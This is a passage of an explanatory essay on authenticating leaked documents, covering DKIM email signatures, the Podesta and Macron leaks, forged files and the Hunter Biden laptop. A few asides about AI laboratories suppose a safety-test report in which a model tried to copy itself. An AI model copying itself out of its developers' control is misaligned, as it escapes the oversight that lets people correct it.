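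The researchers tried about 4,000 codes near each of the two links sent to Satter and found 25 more phishing addresses. They repeated the search around a link sent in June 2016 to Aric Toler, a journalist at the investigative group Bellingcat, and found another 198. Each phishing address contained the target's email address in an easily decoded form, so that the fake sign-in page could display it and look convincing. The 223 links revealed 218 different targets, and the researchers worked out the real identities of about 85 per cent of them.

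The identified targets came from at least 39 countries and included a former Russian prime minister, ambassadors, military officers and energy executives. Journalists, activists, academics and others in civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets.

Nearly all the targets had some connection to matters of interest to the Russian government. One link, apparently a test by the attackers, led to a Google account that someone had also used to register a web domain associated with the hacking group APT28, or Fancy Bear. The US government and several security companies have linked the group to the Russian state. The phishing links encoded their targets' details in the same way as the links sent to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in March 2016. The stolen mail would have been in more than a dozen languages, so reading it all would have required a large, well-funded staff.

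Hulcoop and colleagues still called their evidence of Russian government sponsorship "strong circumstantial—but not conclusive". Different groups can use the same phishing tools. Russian agencies also work through criminal groups and sometimes compete with each other, so two of them might break into the same account without knowing about each other. The researchers also could not trace how the report got from Satter's inbox to CyberBerkut's blog. One group may have stolen it, another edited it and a third published it.

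According to an editor's note in the Daily Herald's *How the Russians hacked the Democrats' emails*, Satter's address was on a list of phishing targets compiled by the security company Secureworks, which attributed the campaign to APT28. The list adds a little to the case against the group by linking it to attempts on Satter's account, but does not establish who rewrote his report. The note also discloses that one of the article's reporters, Raphael Satter, is his son.

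### The Open Society and anti-doping files

CyberBerkut had published altered files before. In November 2015 it released documents stolen from the Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by the financier George Soros. The following year, other files from the same theft appeared on DC Leaks, which The Daily Beast's *Russia's Election Hackers Are Back* describes as a fake leak site created by Russian military intelligence, the GRU. Some documents were in both releases, but the DC Leaks versions did not have the alterations found in CyberBerkut's copies.

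The magazine *Foreign Policy* noticed several of the differences by comparing the two public releases. Hulcoop and colleagues confirmed them, found more, and checked the files against originals from the foundations' technical staff. The Citizen Lab's report discloses that the lab receives money from the Open Society Foundations. This funding matters less here because files released by the hackers' side also contradicted CyberBerkut's version.

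The edits again made Navalny's anti-corruption foundation look foreign-funded. Someone added the foundation as a row in a budget but put a dollar amount in the approval date column. In a strategy paper, someone added three Russian media outlets to a list of supposed grant recipients and changed "news site" to "news sites" without deleting the "an" before it. Office workers make similar mistakes, so neither error would have been strong evidence of tampering without an unaltered copy for comparison.

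The evidence of tampering in the anti-doping leaks is less specific. According to the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016), an intruder repeatedly entered a World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) database account for the Rio Olympics between 25 August and 12 September 2016. A group calling itself Fancy Bear then published athletes' therapeutic use exemptions, which allow them to take a banned substance for a medical condition. WADA said that "not all data released" matched its database, but did not specify which records were wrong. It asked those affected to report any errors they found.

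In October 2018 a US grand jury indicted seven GRU officers over this and other hacking. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* summarises the allegations that the conspirators modified some of the WADA documents, released private or medical information about some 250 athletes, and contacted about 186 reporters to promote it. No court has tested these accusations, and the summary gives no example of an edit. WADA was well placed to detect changes because it held the database, but publishing a comparison like the one in Satter's case would have exposed more medical information. Even the unaltered records could mislead, since an athlete with an exemption had permission to take the drug.

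### Metadata in the Guccifer 2.0 files

When a leaker publishes the file itself, an examiner can look at its metadata, the information a program stores alongside the visible text. A Word file may record who created it, who last saved it, when they did so and which language their computer used. Inconsistencies in these details can expose a false account of where the document came from. But anyone can type a false name into the author field or change the computer's clock before saving.

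On 15 June 2016, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 published several documents and claimed to have hacked the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. An analyst found a user name in Cyrillic letters in the metadata of one document, according to Dark Reading's *Lone Hacker Taking Credit For DNC Breach Is Likely Russian, Says Researcher*. The name was "Felix Edmundovich", the first name and patronymic of Felix Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police. The analyst inferred that the computer was set to Russian.

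emptywheel's *On Metadata and Manipulation* (2017) argues that the person behind Guccifer 2.0 put the Russian traces there on purpose. A spy chief's name is a strange choice for someone trying to hide a connection with Russian intelligence, and another file contained a reference to Che Guevara. Morris (2018), in *The Mysterious DNC Hacker Has Been Confirmed as a Russian Intelligence Front*, later reported that the persona was indeed a cover for Russian military intelligence. The user name had suggested the right country, but it was still poor evidence, since someone who wanted to frame Russia could have typed it just as easily.

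Comparing the files with other copies was more useful. emptywheel's *On the New (and Not-So New) Claims about Guccifer 2.0* notes that the first document, a file on Donald Trump, is otherwise known only as an attachment to an email in the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. Three of the next four documents also matched Podesta attachments, although the metadata differed. Guccifer 2.0 had said the files came from the DNC, but most of these probably did not. *Inside story* (Satter, Donn and Day, 2017) is an Associated Press investigation of the hack. According to the Washington Examiner's *At least one document hacked by Guccifer 2.0 was edited*, a former DNC official told the AP that the word "CONFIDENTIAL" on the published document did not appear in the original. The addition changed no facts in the document but made the leak look more important to reporters.

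### How a mail server signs an email

Some emails carry a cryptographic signature, which offers better protection than metadata. The sender's mail server adds it to each outgoing message as part of an anti-spam system called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM. The receiving server uses it to check that the email came from the domain in the signature, such as hillaryclinton.com, and that nobody changed it on the way.

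1. The sending server computes a hash of the message body, including any attachments. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes.
2. The server selects some of the email's headers, usually including the sender, recipients, date and subject. It computes a second hash from these headers and the body hash.
3. The server signs the second hash with a private key, a secret number that only the mail provider should have, and adds the signature to the email.
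4. The receiving server reads the signing domain and the name of the key from the email. It then fetches the matching public key from the Domain Name System, the internet's public directory of domain names.
5. The receiving server recomputes both hashes and uses the public key to check the signature. If the body or a signed header has changed, the check normally fails.

In RSA, the common version, the sending server treats the second hash as a number *h* and computes the signature *s* = *h*<sup>*d*</sup> mod *n*, where *d* is the private key and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The public key is *n* and another number, *e*, chosen so that *s*<sup>*e*</sup> mod *n* gives *h* again. (Real systems add padding to *h* before signing.) Anyone can therefore check a signature, but a forger needs *d* to make one, and the known way to calculate *d* from the public key is to find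 the prime factors of *n*.

This is practical only if *n* is small. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris showed that he could use rented computers to crack Google's 512-bit keys within hours, and he forged emails from the company's founders. Google then moved to longer keys. The key that signed the Clinton campaign's mail had 1,024 bits, while the largest such number anyone had publicly factored by 2016 had 768.

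### Checking the Podesta emails

WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's stolen emails in October 2016. One contained a message from Donna Brazile, a Democratic official and CNN commentator, with the subject line "From time to time I get the questions in advance". It gave the wording of a question about the death penalty, including the figure of 1,414 executions since 1976. The day after Brazile sent it, Clinton was asked a very similar question with the same figure at a televised event. In Fox News' *Donna Brazile on claims Democrats incited campaign violence*, Brazile denies having received questions from CNN and says she has seen "so many doctored emails".

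Robert Graham, a security researcher, tested the email in Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016). He downloaded the raw message from WikiLeaks and opened it in a mail program with a DKIM checker, which fetched the campaign's public key and reported a valid signature. When Graham added a Trump slogan to the top of the message, the check failed. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed.

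The signature came from hillaryclinton.com, so it covered the campaign's reply, including its quotation of Brazile's message, but not her original email. Someone at the campaign could have changed the quotation before replying, but the hackers could not have added the quotation afterwards without the private key, which Podesta's password would not have given them. Brazile acknowledged in 2017 that she had sent such emails and said she regretted it.

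Other people checked more of the archive. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, found valid signatures on a couple of messages that had made the news, and thought that even a state would find such signatures "pretty hard" to forge. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, tested nearly 23,000 of the emails and reported the results in *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*. About a quarter passed and another quarter failed. The headline overstates the result, since the test confirmed fewer than 6,000 messages, but the failures do not show that anyone altered the others.

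ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC*, a guide for journalists, explains why a genuine email can fail a DKIM signature check. Some mail servers make harmless changes, such as adding a space at the end of a message, which can break the signature. The domain's owner may also have replaced the public key since the email was sent. Graham saved a copy of the campaign's key on his blog so that people could still check its emails after the key changed.

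Many genuine emails have no signature. In 2017 ProPublica wanted to check emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of Trump's lawyers, whose firm's server did not sign its mail. But the recipient used Gmail, and Google had added its own signature when the message arrived, under a related system called Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), so ProPublica could confirm that its copy matched the one its source had received. It needed the original message as an attachment, because ordinary forwarding removes the headers that contain the signature.

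Even a valid signature does not prove who sent an email, since a colleague or an intruder may have used the account. One commenter on Graham's post, who said he had helped to write DKIM, added that some servers accept mail from anyone on an office network without a password. A signature from such a server would show only that the email came from somewhere inside the office. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign whatever they like.

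The DKIM signature also covers each email separately, so a leaker can publish a proposal with a valid signature and leave out the reply that rejected it. A DKIM check will not reveal the omission. The signature protects an attachment only as part of the email. When someone publishes an attachment on its own, as Guccifer 2.0 apparently did with Podesta's files, readers have no signature to check and cannot see what the sender wrote about it. If the full email had a valid signature, adding "CONFIDENTIAL" to the attachment would have broken it.

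### The case for publishing old keys

DKIM's designers wanted to protect emails for the few minutes or hours they take to arrive, but anyone with a copy of the public key can still check the signatures years later. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and in 2020 Graham used archived copies of it to check a 2015 email from the Hunter Biden laptop.

The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks that letting people verify old emails by their signatures does more harm than good. In *Ok Google*, a 2020 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, he argues that anyone who steals a mailbox also gets proof that its contents are authentic, which makes the emails more useful for blackmail. He wants Google to replace its keys every few weeks and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so the signature would no longer prove that a stolen email was real.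 New mail would still have the protection it needs against spam.

*KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, proposes a more elaborate system with the same aim. Some people who run their own mail servers have adopted the simple version. In rya.nc's *DKIM privates*, the owner of one domain describes a script that has changed the domain's keys every day for more than three years and published the expired ones. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a free tool that lets other administrators do the same.

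Publishing old DKIM keys would make it harder for journalists to confirm a genuine leak and easier for a guilty sender to deny one. ProPublica valued DKIM because it offered a "mathematical guarantee" against tampering between the source's inbox and the newsroom, and the Associated Press has published its own checking tool. Green accepts that people often approve when reporters use DKIM on politicians' emails, but points out that the same signatures help criminals who steal from innocent people.

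He also raises the possibility that an intelligence service has already stolen some of Google's old private keys. If so, it can forge emails that pass the signature check while everyone else believes this is impossible. Publishing the keys would remove that advantage because nobody would trust the signatures any more.

Green's argument is persuasive for most private mail, but his proposal would make emails harder to authenticate in a dispute over an AI rule. An email approving a forbidden training run might come to light a year after the run, long after the provider had published the private key. A whistleblower who receives the email could reduce the problem by recording its hash with a public timestamping service while the key is still secret. The timestamp would later show that the signed message existed before outsiders could have forged it. Green acknowledges that this would work, but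 it would not help with old emails that nobody had timestamped.

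## The Macron leaks of May 2017

David Satter could expose the changes to his stolen report because he still had the original. Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign also had its originals when files stolen from its staff appeared online two days before the 2017 French election. However, the campaign had planted fake documents in its own accounts to mislead the hackers, so proving that a file was fake did not establish whether the campaign or the hackers had written it.

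The affair was a hack-and-leak operation, in which private files are stolen and then published for political effect. Jeangène Vilmer (2019) gives a detailed account in *The “Macron Leaks” Operation*, produced by the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, with a research institute of the French defence ministry. He openly admires the Macron campaign's response, so his claims about the fakes need checking against the evidence he gives.

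### From the first forgeries to the vote

Macron, a centrist former economy minister, faced Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Front in the second round on Sunday 7 May. French law bars candidates from making public statements or giving interviews during a 44-hour electoral silence, which runs from midnight on Friday until the last polls close at 8 p.m. on Sunday.

Hackers had been sending phishing emails to Macron's staff since December 2016. One email offered advice on resisting cyberattacks and came from an address one letter different from that of Mounir Mahjoubi, the campaign's digital manager. The hackers got into the accounts of at least five people close to Macron, including his speechwriter and the campaign treasurer. The latest stolen email is dated 24 April, which left up to eleven days to edit the files before their release.

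| Paris time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 3 May, 7 p.m. | An anonymous user posts two papers on the message board 4chan. They appear to show that Macron has a company in Nevis and a secret bank account in the Cayman Islands. |
| Just before 11 p.m. | In a televised debate, Le Pen says she hopes nobody will discover that Macron has an account in the Bahamas. |
| Friday 5 May, morning | The same user promises more files. Someone uploads the stolen files to Archive.org, probably also that morning. |
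| 7.37 p.m. | William Craddick, the founder of the American website Disobedient Media, announces a "major leak" on Twitter. |
| 7.59 p.m. | Links to the files appear on the text-sharing site PasteBin. |
| 8.35 p.m. | The links appear on 4chan. |
| 8.49 p.m. | Jack Posobiec, an American pro-Trump activist, shares them with the hashtag #MacronLeaks. |
| 9.31 p.m. | WikiLeaks tweets a link to the files. |
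| 10 p.m. | The campaign alerts France's broadcasting regulator. |
| 11.30 p.m. | The regulator asks broadcasters not to pass on election information from online platforms. |
| 11.56 p.m. | The campaign issues a statement, four minutes before the electoral silence begins. |
| Saturday 6 May | The electoral commission asks the media not to report what is in the files. |
| Sunday 7 May | Macron wins with 66.1 per cent of the vote. |

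Press reports gave the size of the release as either 9 or 15 gigabytes. Both are right, since the archive was 9.2 gigabytes compressed and about 15 uncompressed.

The hashtag appeared in 47,000 tweets within three and a half hours and in almost half a million within a day. Those totals include tweets from people mocking the leak and from automated accounts, of which the data scientist Emilio Ferrara identified nearly 18,000. By Saturday morning most of the popular tweets were in French, and the conversation had become more critical of the leakers.

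In its statement, the campaign said hackers had taken the files from staff accounts some weeks earlier. It added that the people circulating them had mixed "many fake documents" with the authentic ones, but it did not list the fakes. The electoral commission warned the media that spreading false information could be a criminal offence.

### Which files were fake

The offshore papers are the clearest forgeries, and researchers and news organisations quickly exposed them. Bivol, a Bulgarian investigative website, found that both files had last been modified on the morning of 3 May, and that the scans came from two professional Canon machines, one of which cost more than $100,000. Bivol inferred that the forger had access to a large organisation's equipment, though it acknowledged that someone could have faked the metadata.

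These papers appeared two days before the stolen files, so they cannot be evidence that anyone tampered with the campaign's emails. Media Manipulation Casebook's *#MacronLeaks*, a later case study, obscures this difference in timing by treating the papers and the nine-gigabyte archive as a single release on 3 May.

The evidence about the archive itself is weaker. The Intercept (2017) reported that security researchers had found some apparent fakes, including a receipt for illegal drugs that an elderly politician had supposedly bought with bitcoin and asked the seller to send to his parliamentary office under his own name. The story is very hard to believe, but the researchers were judging its plausibility and had no original to compare the receipt with.

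Jeangène Vilmer gives two more examples: a message containing the words "don't forget to buy c. for the boss", which hinted at cocaine, and one that put Macron on the mailing list of a gay underwear brand. He argues that the hackers altered files because they had found nothing damaging, and he calls the release a tainted leak. He may be right, but he does not compare the messages with unaltered versions, whereas Hulcoop and colleagues did so for Satter's report.

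The metadata of the treasurer's 32 bookkeeping spreadsheets contained Russian text and listed Georgiy Petrovich Roshka as the last person to edit them. If the metadata is genuine, someone outside the campaign saved the spreadsheets after the theft. That person might have changed the figures or only opened the files and saved them again. The campaign could have found out whether the figures were changed by comparing the spreadsheets with its own accounts.

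Other material misled readers without being forged. A folder named "Macron_201705", which seemed to hold new information about the candidate, contained papers from 2002 about a SIM card manufacturer and the businessman Ziad Takieddine. Macron was a student at the time and had no connection with Takieddine. A tweet that used the folder to ask whether Macron was arming the Islamic State group was shared almost 2,000 times. Posobiec described a routine document about the campaign's financial insurance as a "huge new life insurance policy" for Macron.

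WikiLeaks said at first that it had found no fakes. Its first tweet about the leak called it significant and argued that it was "not economically feasible to fabricate the whole". That is a good reason to think most of the archive was genuine, but a few false files are enough to taint a leak, and WikiLeaks had very little time to look for them.

The campaign's own statements about individual files are not reliable either, because the campaign, though a victim of theft, took advantage of the liar's dividend. One of Macron's colleagues later said that the obvious fakes had "allowed us to pass off real emails as fakes". He gave the example of an authentic email in which a manager wrote that the campaign would have to lay off as many employees as possible after 5 May.

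### The campaign's decoys

Mahjoubi described the decoys in interviews after the election. When a phishing email arrived, the campaign could answer it with a mix of real and false passwords, so the hackers had to work out which ones were useful. The campaign also created false accounts and filled them with false documents to waste the hackers' time. Mahjoubi confirmed that some of this material had ended up in the leak.

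One likely decoy is an email, in the name of the campaign's director of general affairs, about a plan to scrap France's Airbus A400M military aircraft after the election and buy Boeing models instead. The recipients, "David Teubey" and "Greg Latache", share their names with characters invented by two French comedians. The sender copied in "Bill Trumendous", a character from the French spy comedy *OSS 117: Lost in Rio*, at a CIA address. Jeangène Vilmer concludes from these jokes that the campaign wrote the email. That seems likely, although French supporters of Le Pen would have known the same comedies.

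A fake in a leak usually gives examiners reason to suspect the leaker and to trust the other files less. Decoys weaken this inference because a hacker who copied a mailbox without changing anything would also have copied its decoys. The fake would then not help examiners tell whether the hacker had altered the remaining files.

A DKIM signature shows only that an email has not changed since the mail server signed it. A decoy that campaign staff sent through a server using DKIM would therefore pass the check like any other message.

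An AI laboratory that copied this tactic could damage its own defence. If it planted a false memo about a self-copying model to catch intruders, an employee might find the memo and report it in good faith. The laboratory would say that the memo was bait, but a guilty laboratory would say the same about a real memo. It could protect itself by giving an independent body a hash of each decoy on the day it was made. The record would have to predate the accusation, since anyone can write a list of decoys afterwards.

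### How many emails were verified

On 31 July 2017 WikiLeaks published a searchable archive of the stolen emails. According to its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2017), the archive held 71,848 emails with 26,506 attachments from 4,493 senders. WikiLeaks said it had verified 21,075 of the emails. VOA's *Wikileaks Publishes 20,000 Leaked Emails from Macron’s Campaign* explains that WikiLeaks verified these by checking their DKIM signatures and posted the rest "for context".

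The figure of 21,075 is therefore the number of verified emails, about 29 per cent of the total. Jeangène Vilmer mistakenly gives it as the number of emails in the whole leak.

The other 50,773 emails are unverified but, as with the Podesta emails, not necessarily fake. For instance, the copy of an email in the sender's "sent" folder often has no signature because the server adds it later. The treasurer's spreadsheets were in a separate folder, so no email signature covered them.

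A journalist who had investigated the leak for a year estimated that only around 80 per cent of it was genuine. If that applied to the emails, more than 14,000 of them would be false. Far fewer examples have been published, so the estimate needs much more support than it has received. The archive was largely real and contained some fakes, but the evidence does not establish how many.

### Who was responsible

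Different people may have forged the offshore papers, stolen the emails and published them. The user who posted the offshore papers also advertised a website that shared technical infrastructure with *The Daily Stormer*, an American neo-Nazi site. The newspaper *Le Monde* concluded that English-speaking neo-Nazis had probably published the papers.

Jeangène Vilmer thinks the same people were behind the release on 5 May, because the user had promised more files that morning. But the first post came from a Latvian internet address and the second from an American one, and the second poster said someone had passed him the files. Jeangène Vilmer also suspects that Craddick or an associate posted the links on 4chan, since Craddick had announced the leak almost an hour earlier. That would not explain where Craddick got the files.

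Private companies offered the first technical evidence about the theft. In April 2017, the Japanese security company Trend Micro attributed the phishing to APT28, a group linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. ThreatConnect, an American company, found that the hackers had registered their fake web addresses in ways that APT28 had used before, but it could not confirm Trend Micro's conclusion. After the leak, the company Flashpoint attributed the operation to APT28 with "moderate confidence". Thomas Rid, a professor who studies cyberattacks, put the probability of a Russian operation at about 60 per cent.

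The French authorities were more cautious. Guillaume Poupard, the head of the national cybersecurity agency, said on 1 June 2017 that the attack was so simple that "it could have been practically anyone".

*The Insider*, an independent Russian news outlet, later found Roshka, whose name was in the spreadsheets, on the list of participants at a 2016 conference. He was registered as a specialist in Military Unit 26165, part of the GRU. Robert Graham, who had tested the Podesta emails, had warned that he could have planted such a name himself. But few people would have known to plant Roshka's name, unlike that of the Soviet spy chief in the Guccifer 2.0 files. The spreadsheets are therefore better evidence of Russian involvement than those files, although someone who wanted to frame Russia might have found the same conference list.

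In October 2020 an American grand jury indicted six GRU officers over a series of cyberattacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020) lists phishing and "hack-and-leak efforts" against Macron's party in April and May 2017 among the allegations. It accuses one officer, Anatoliy Kovalev, of developing the techniques and messages used to target party officials. No court has tested the charges at trial.

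France did not publicly blame Russia until 29 April 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) condemned the GRU for using APT28 in attacks on French interests, including attempts to destabilise the 2017 elections. According to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*, this was France's first such statement. An AFP report in The Moscow Times, *France Accuses Russian Military Intelligence of Repeated Cyberattacks* (2025), confirms that the accusation covered Macron's campaign.

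The American and French governments both blame the GRU but name different groups within it. The American indictment names Unit 74455, which security researchers call Sandworm, while France names APT28, which American prosecutors have associated with Unit 26165. The accounts may be compatible, because American prosecutors had alleged that both units took part in the 2016 operation against the Democrats.

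This evidence makes a strong case that the GRU tried to hack the campaign, and a weaker one that it controlled the release. It does not establish who wrote the fakes, and neither the French statement nor the Justice Department's announcement attributes any particular false file to the GRU.

### Why the leak had so little effect

Macron had consistently led Le Pen by 20 to 25 percentage points in the polls. Jeangène Vilmer accepts that Macron would probably have won even if France had been less well prepared, so the result is poor evidence that any particular defence worked. Raphael Satter of the Associated Press wrote that the leak had little if any impact, but that could have been true even without the decoys or the electoral commission's warning.

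The timing probably mattered. The leakers waited until the last evening, which left the campaign almost no chance to reply but also left less than two days to persuade voters. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, later said the leak had come too late to affect the election. The late release also made people suspicious of the leakers' motives.

French law strengthened this effect by silencing the candidates, and the electoral commission could speak to the media as a neutral body. Jeangène Vilmer points out that these protections exist only during elections. Someone who accuses an AI laboratory of breaking a rule can publish files over several months, wait for the laboratory to deny each one, and then release another that appears to contradict the denial. No authority could ask news organisations around the world to hold off reporting on the files while it investigated.

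Most of the traditional French media agreed to wait until after the vote to investigate and publish the documents. *Le Monde* promised to publish any revelations once it had checked them. Reporters could do the same with a leak alleging that an AI rule was broken, and without a deadline they would have more time to check it well. But if the French files had contained proof of a serious crime, most voters would have learned about it only after choosing a president.

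The leaked files gave reporters little reason to hurry. Julien Cadot, a journalist at the French technology site Numerama, found them "utterly banal" in his first review, which turned up briefing notes, bills and a restaurant booking. The banality was partly deliberate, because Macron's staff used email for routine matters, encrypted apps for confidential ones and face-to-face meetings for the most sensitive.

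An AI laboratory could not rely on its files being dull, because a legitimate safety test may produce a report that a model tried to copy itself. Such a report would alarm readers even if the laboratory had followed every rule. Keeping sensitive decisions out of writing would reduce what a hacker could steal, but it would leave an innocent laboratory with fewer records to disprove a forged memo.

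The decoys may have slowed the hackers, but Mahjoubi's account does not establish by how much, and the hackers still obtained and released a large archive. The decoys' clearest benefit was to make people doubt the whole leak, including the genuine emails. A regulator investigating an AI company could not accept that doubt as a defence, because it would have to find out which files were genuine.

The leak also spread poorly in France. American activists started the hashtag in English, and Ferrara found that most of the users who engaged with it were foreigners who already followed far-right topics. An accusation that a large AI company broke a rule would have an international audience from the start, so a forger would gain less from knowing any one country's language and politics.

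An AI company could more easily copy the preparations made before the leak. In October 2016 the French cybersecurity agency held a workshop for political parties, and every party invited except the National Front attended. The Macron campaign had also been speaking publicly since February 2017 about attempts to hack it, so its claim on 5 May that hackers had stolen the files was already credible. An AI company could likewise report a break-in when it discovers one, before anything leaks. The report would support a later claim that the files were stolen, but not a claim that they were false.

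Independent researchers also helped. Several had been watching the networks that attacked Macron for months, and within hours they could show that American far-right accounts had started the hashtag. News coverage then turned from the contents of the files to the people promoting them. Researchers could use the same method to trace who was spreading an accusation that an AI rule was broken, but this wouldn't show whether the leak behind it was forged, because a rival government would have as much reason to promote a genuine leak.

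## Genuine documents denied or misdescribed, 2019 to 2024

One of Emmanuel Macron's colleagues admitted that the campaign had passed off real emails as fakes. People can also mistake a genuine document for a fake without encouragement from the accused, because it often reaches them through someone they have good reason to distrust. Even when they accept a document as genuine, they can base a false accusation on it.

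### The UK-US trade papers

In October 2019 an anonymous Reddit user posted British government papers on early trade talks with the United States. Few people noticed until 27 November, two weeks before a general election. That day Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition Labour Party, held up 451 pages of them at a press conference and said they proved that the Conservative government would put the National Health Service up for sale. The government disputed his reading but did not claim that the papers were forged.

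On 6 December Reddit linked the post to Secondary Infektion, a Russian influence operation with a long record of forgery. Graphika, a New York company that studies online influence campaigns, dates the operation from January 2014 to early 2020. Its report *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) traced at least 2,500 pieces of content to the operation, in seven languages and on more than 300 platforms. The operators posted only once from most of their accounts and then abandoned them. One forgery, described by Courthouse News, was a tweet in the name of US senator Marco Rubio alleging a British plot to help the Democrats with deepfakes, realistic fake recordings made with AI.

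The British government had the originals of the trade papers and a strong motive to expose a forgery during an election campaign. Its failure to do so was better evidence of whether the papers were genuine than the operation's record, which suggested they were fake. In July 2020 the government said that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the election by promoting the leaked papers, which it described as illicitly acquired.

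The papers recorded preliminary talks in which American officials raised subjects such as drug patents, but they contained no agreement to sell any part of the health service. A voter could therefore have believed that the papers were genuine, that Russia had spread them and that Corbyn had overstated what they proved.

The EU's disinformation unit concluded in EUvsDisinfo's *Secondary Infektion* that the operation had invested heavily in forged letters, blog posts and articles without achieving anything. The trade papers were a clear exception, since a party leader built a campaign event around them. Graphika could not identify the organisation behind the operation, according to the Information Professionals Association's *New Secondary Infektion Report Traces Large Scale Russian Information Operations Campaign*.

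### The Hunter Biden laptop

In October 2020 the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that Hunter Biden, son of presidential candidate Joe Biden, had apparently left at a Delaware repair shop. The shop's owner said he gave the material to the FBI and a copy to Rudy Giuliani, Donald Trump's lawyer, who shared it with the newspaper. Facebook and Twitter restricted the story.

Fifty-one former intelligence officials then signed a letter saying that the emergence of the emails had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation". They added that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement. These caveats were soon left out of the political argument. Snopes' *Latest in the Hunter Biden Laptop Saga* (2022) reports that Joe Biden called the laptop a "Russian plant" in a presidential debate.

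The suspicion was understandable, because Russian military intelligence had published stolen emails before the previous election and this story also came from a partisan source just before a vote. But these reasons all concerned how the emails had arrived. Robert Graham, who had tested the Podesta emails in 2016, checked the DKIM signature on one of the laptop emails before the end of October. In the Washington Examiner's *Cybersecurity expert says Hunter Biden email about former VP meeting Burisma official*, he says the original reporters "could and should have verified" it themselves.

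In that email, an adviser to the Ukrainian gas company Burisma thanked Hunter Biden for the opportunity to meet his father. The signature was valid, but it could not show whether the meeting had happened or what anyone had discussed.

The fullest public examination came in March 2022, when Timberg, Viser and Hamburger (2022) reported in the *Washington Post* on a portable hard drive that supposedly held the laptop's data. According to the Star Tribune's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity*, the Post had obtained the drive the year before from a conservative researcher who once worked for Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Post had it examined by Jake Williams, a security expert, and Matthew Green, the cryptographer who wants Google to publish its old DKIM keys.

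The drive held nearly 129,000 emails. Hot Air, a conservative blog, reported in *Some of the material on Hunter Biden's laptop is definitely real* (2022) that cryptographic signatures confirmed about 22,000 of them, which is about 17 per cent. According to the *Post*, as quoted by Fox News, the two experts could not verify most of the data, but neither found clear evidence of tampering.

Poor chain of custody was one reason so much remained undecided. According to emptywheel, the experts found that people other than Hunter Biden had written files to the drive both before and after the *New York Post*'s first stories, in some cases long after the FBI had taken the laptop. Copying or opening files can overwrite the dates and logs that examiners use to reconstruct their history, and anyone who can write files to a drive can add false ones. The experts could still check the signed emails, but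 not the photographs, text documents or unsigned emails.

An examiner hired by CBS News studied a copy of the data from Hunter Biden's laptop that came more directly from the repair shop, and he reached a firmer conclusion. He found no sign of tampering, and CBS published his findings in November 2022. In June 2024 federal prosecutors used the laptop as evidence when they tried Biden on gun charges.

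Politicians have since overstated the findings. The House Intelligence Committee, then under Republican control, wrote in a report that "the contents of Hunter Biden's laptop have since been authenticated". This fairly answers the claim that Russia invented the laptop, but it doesn't mean that every file on every copy is genuine.

According to another Republican-drafted report, quoted in the House Judiciary Committee's *Facebook execs suppressed Hunter Biden laptop scandal*, the FBI had seized and authenticated the laptop months before the story appeared. If so, the FBI had already answered the question that journalists and voters were arguing about. American officials had also withheld the forged Niger papers, but this time the withheld information would have supported the documents.

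### Russia's charge against laboratories in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it published documents that it said came from captured Ukrainian laboratories and proved that the United States had been running a biological weapons programme there. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) describes this as an escalation of Russia's decade-long, low-level campaign.

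The papers included lists of bacteria and viruses, records of their destruction and descriptions of research projects. Russia also relied on a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry, which the Russian Foreign Ministry cited in *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022). The agreement was real, and neither government had hidden it. It was part of an American programme that helped former Soviet states secure dangerous pathogens and detect outbreaks. Ukrainian scientists ran the laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation*.

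Outsiders could not trace the captured papers from the laboratories to Moscow, just as the scientists in Korea in 1952 could not trace the insects their hosts gave them. But the charge would have failed even if every paper had been authentic. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but allows laboratories to keep dangerous pathogens for medical work. No one can tell from a list of strains why a laboratory holds them. The destruction records also had an innocent explanation, since the World Health Organization had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens in case the fighting released them.

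In *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry argued that the state of public health in Ukraine was important for judging what the laboratories did and why. The question is reasonable, but a country with serious outbreaks has an obvious peaceful reason to accept help with its laboratories.

An accuser can use authentic papers to support a false accusation. The accuser proves something true and undisputed, such as American funding or the presence of a pathogen, then asserts a hostile purpose that the papers do not establish.

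Russia took the charge to the UN Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May 2022 (Quinn, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*, 2022). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the first meeting that the UN knew of no such weapons programme. Think Global Health's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention's Contributions to Global Health Security* lists her among those who "unequivocally dismissed" the charge. That wording is slightly too strong, since the UN had not investigated the charge.

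Russia then used the convention's two procedures for suspected violations. Article V obliges member states to consult each other and cooperate in solving problems, and later conferences added the option of a formal meeting open to all members. The only previous formal meeting, in 1997, did not settle Cuba's accusation that the United States had dropped crop-eating insects from an aircraft.

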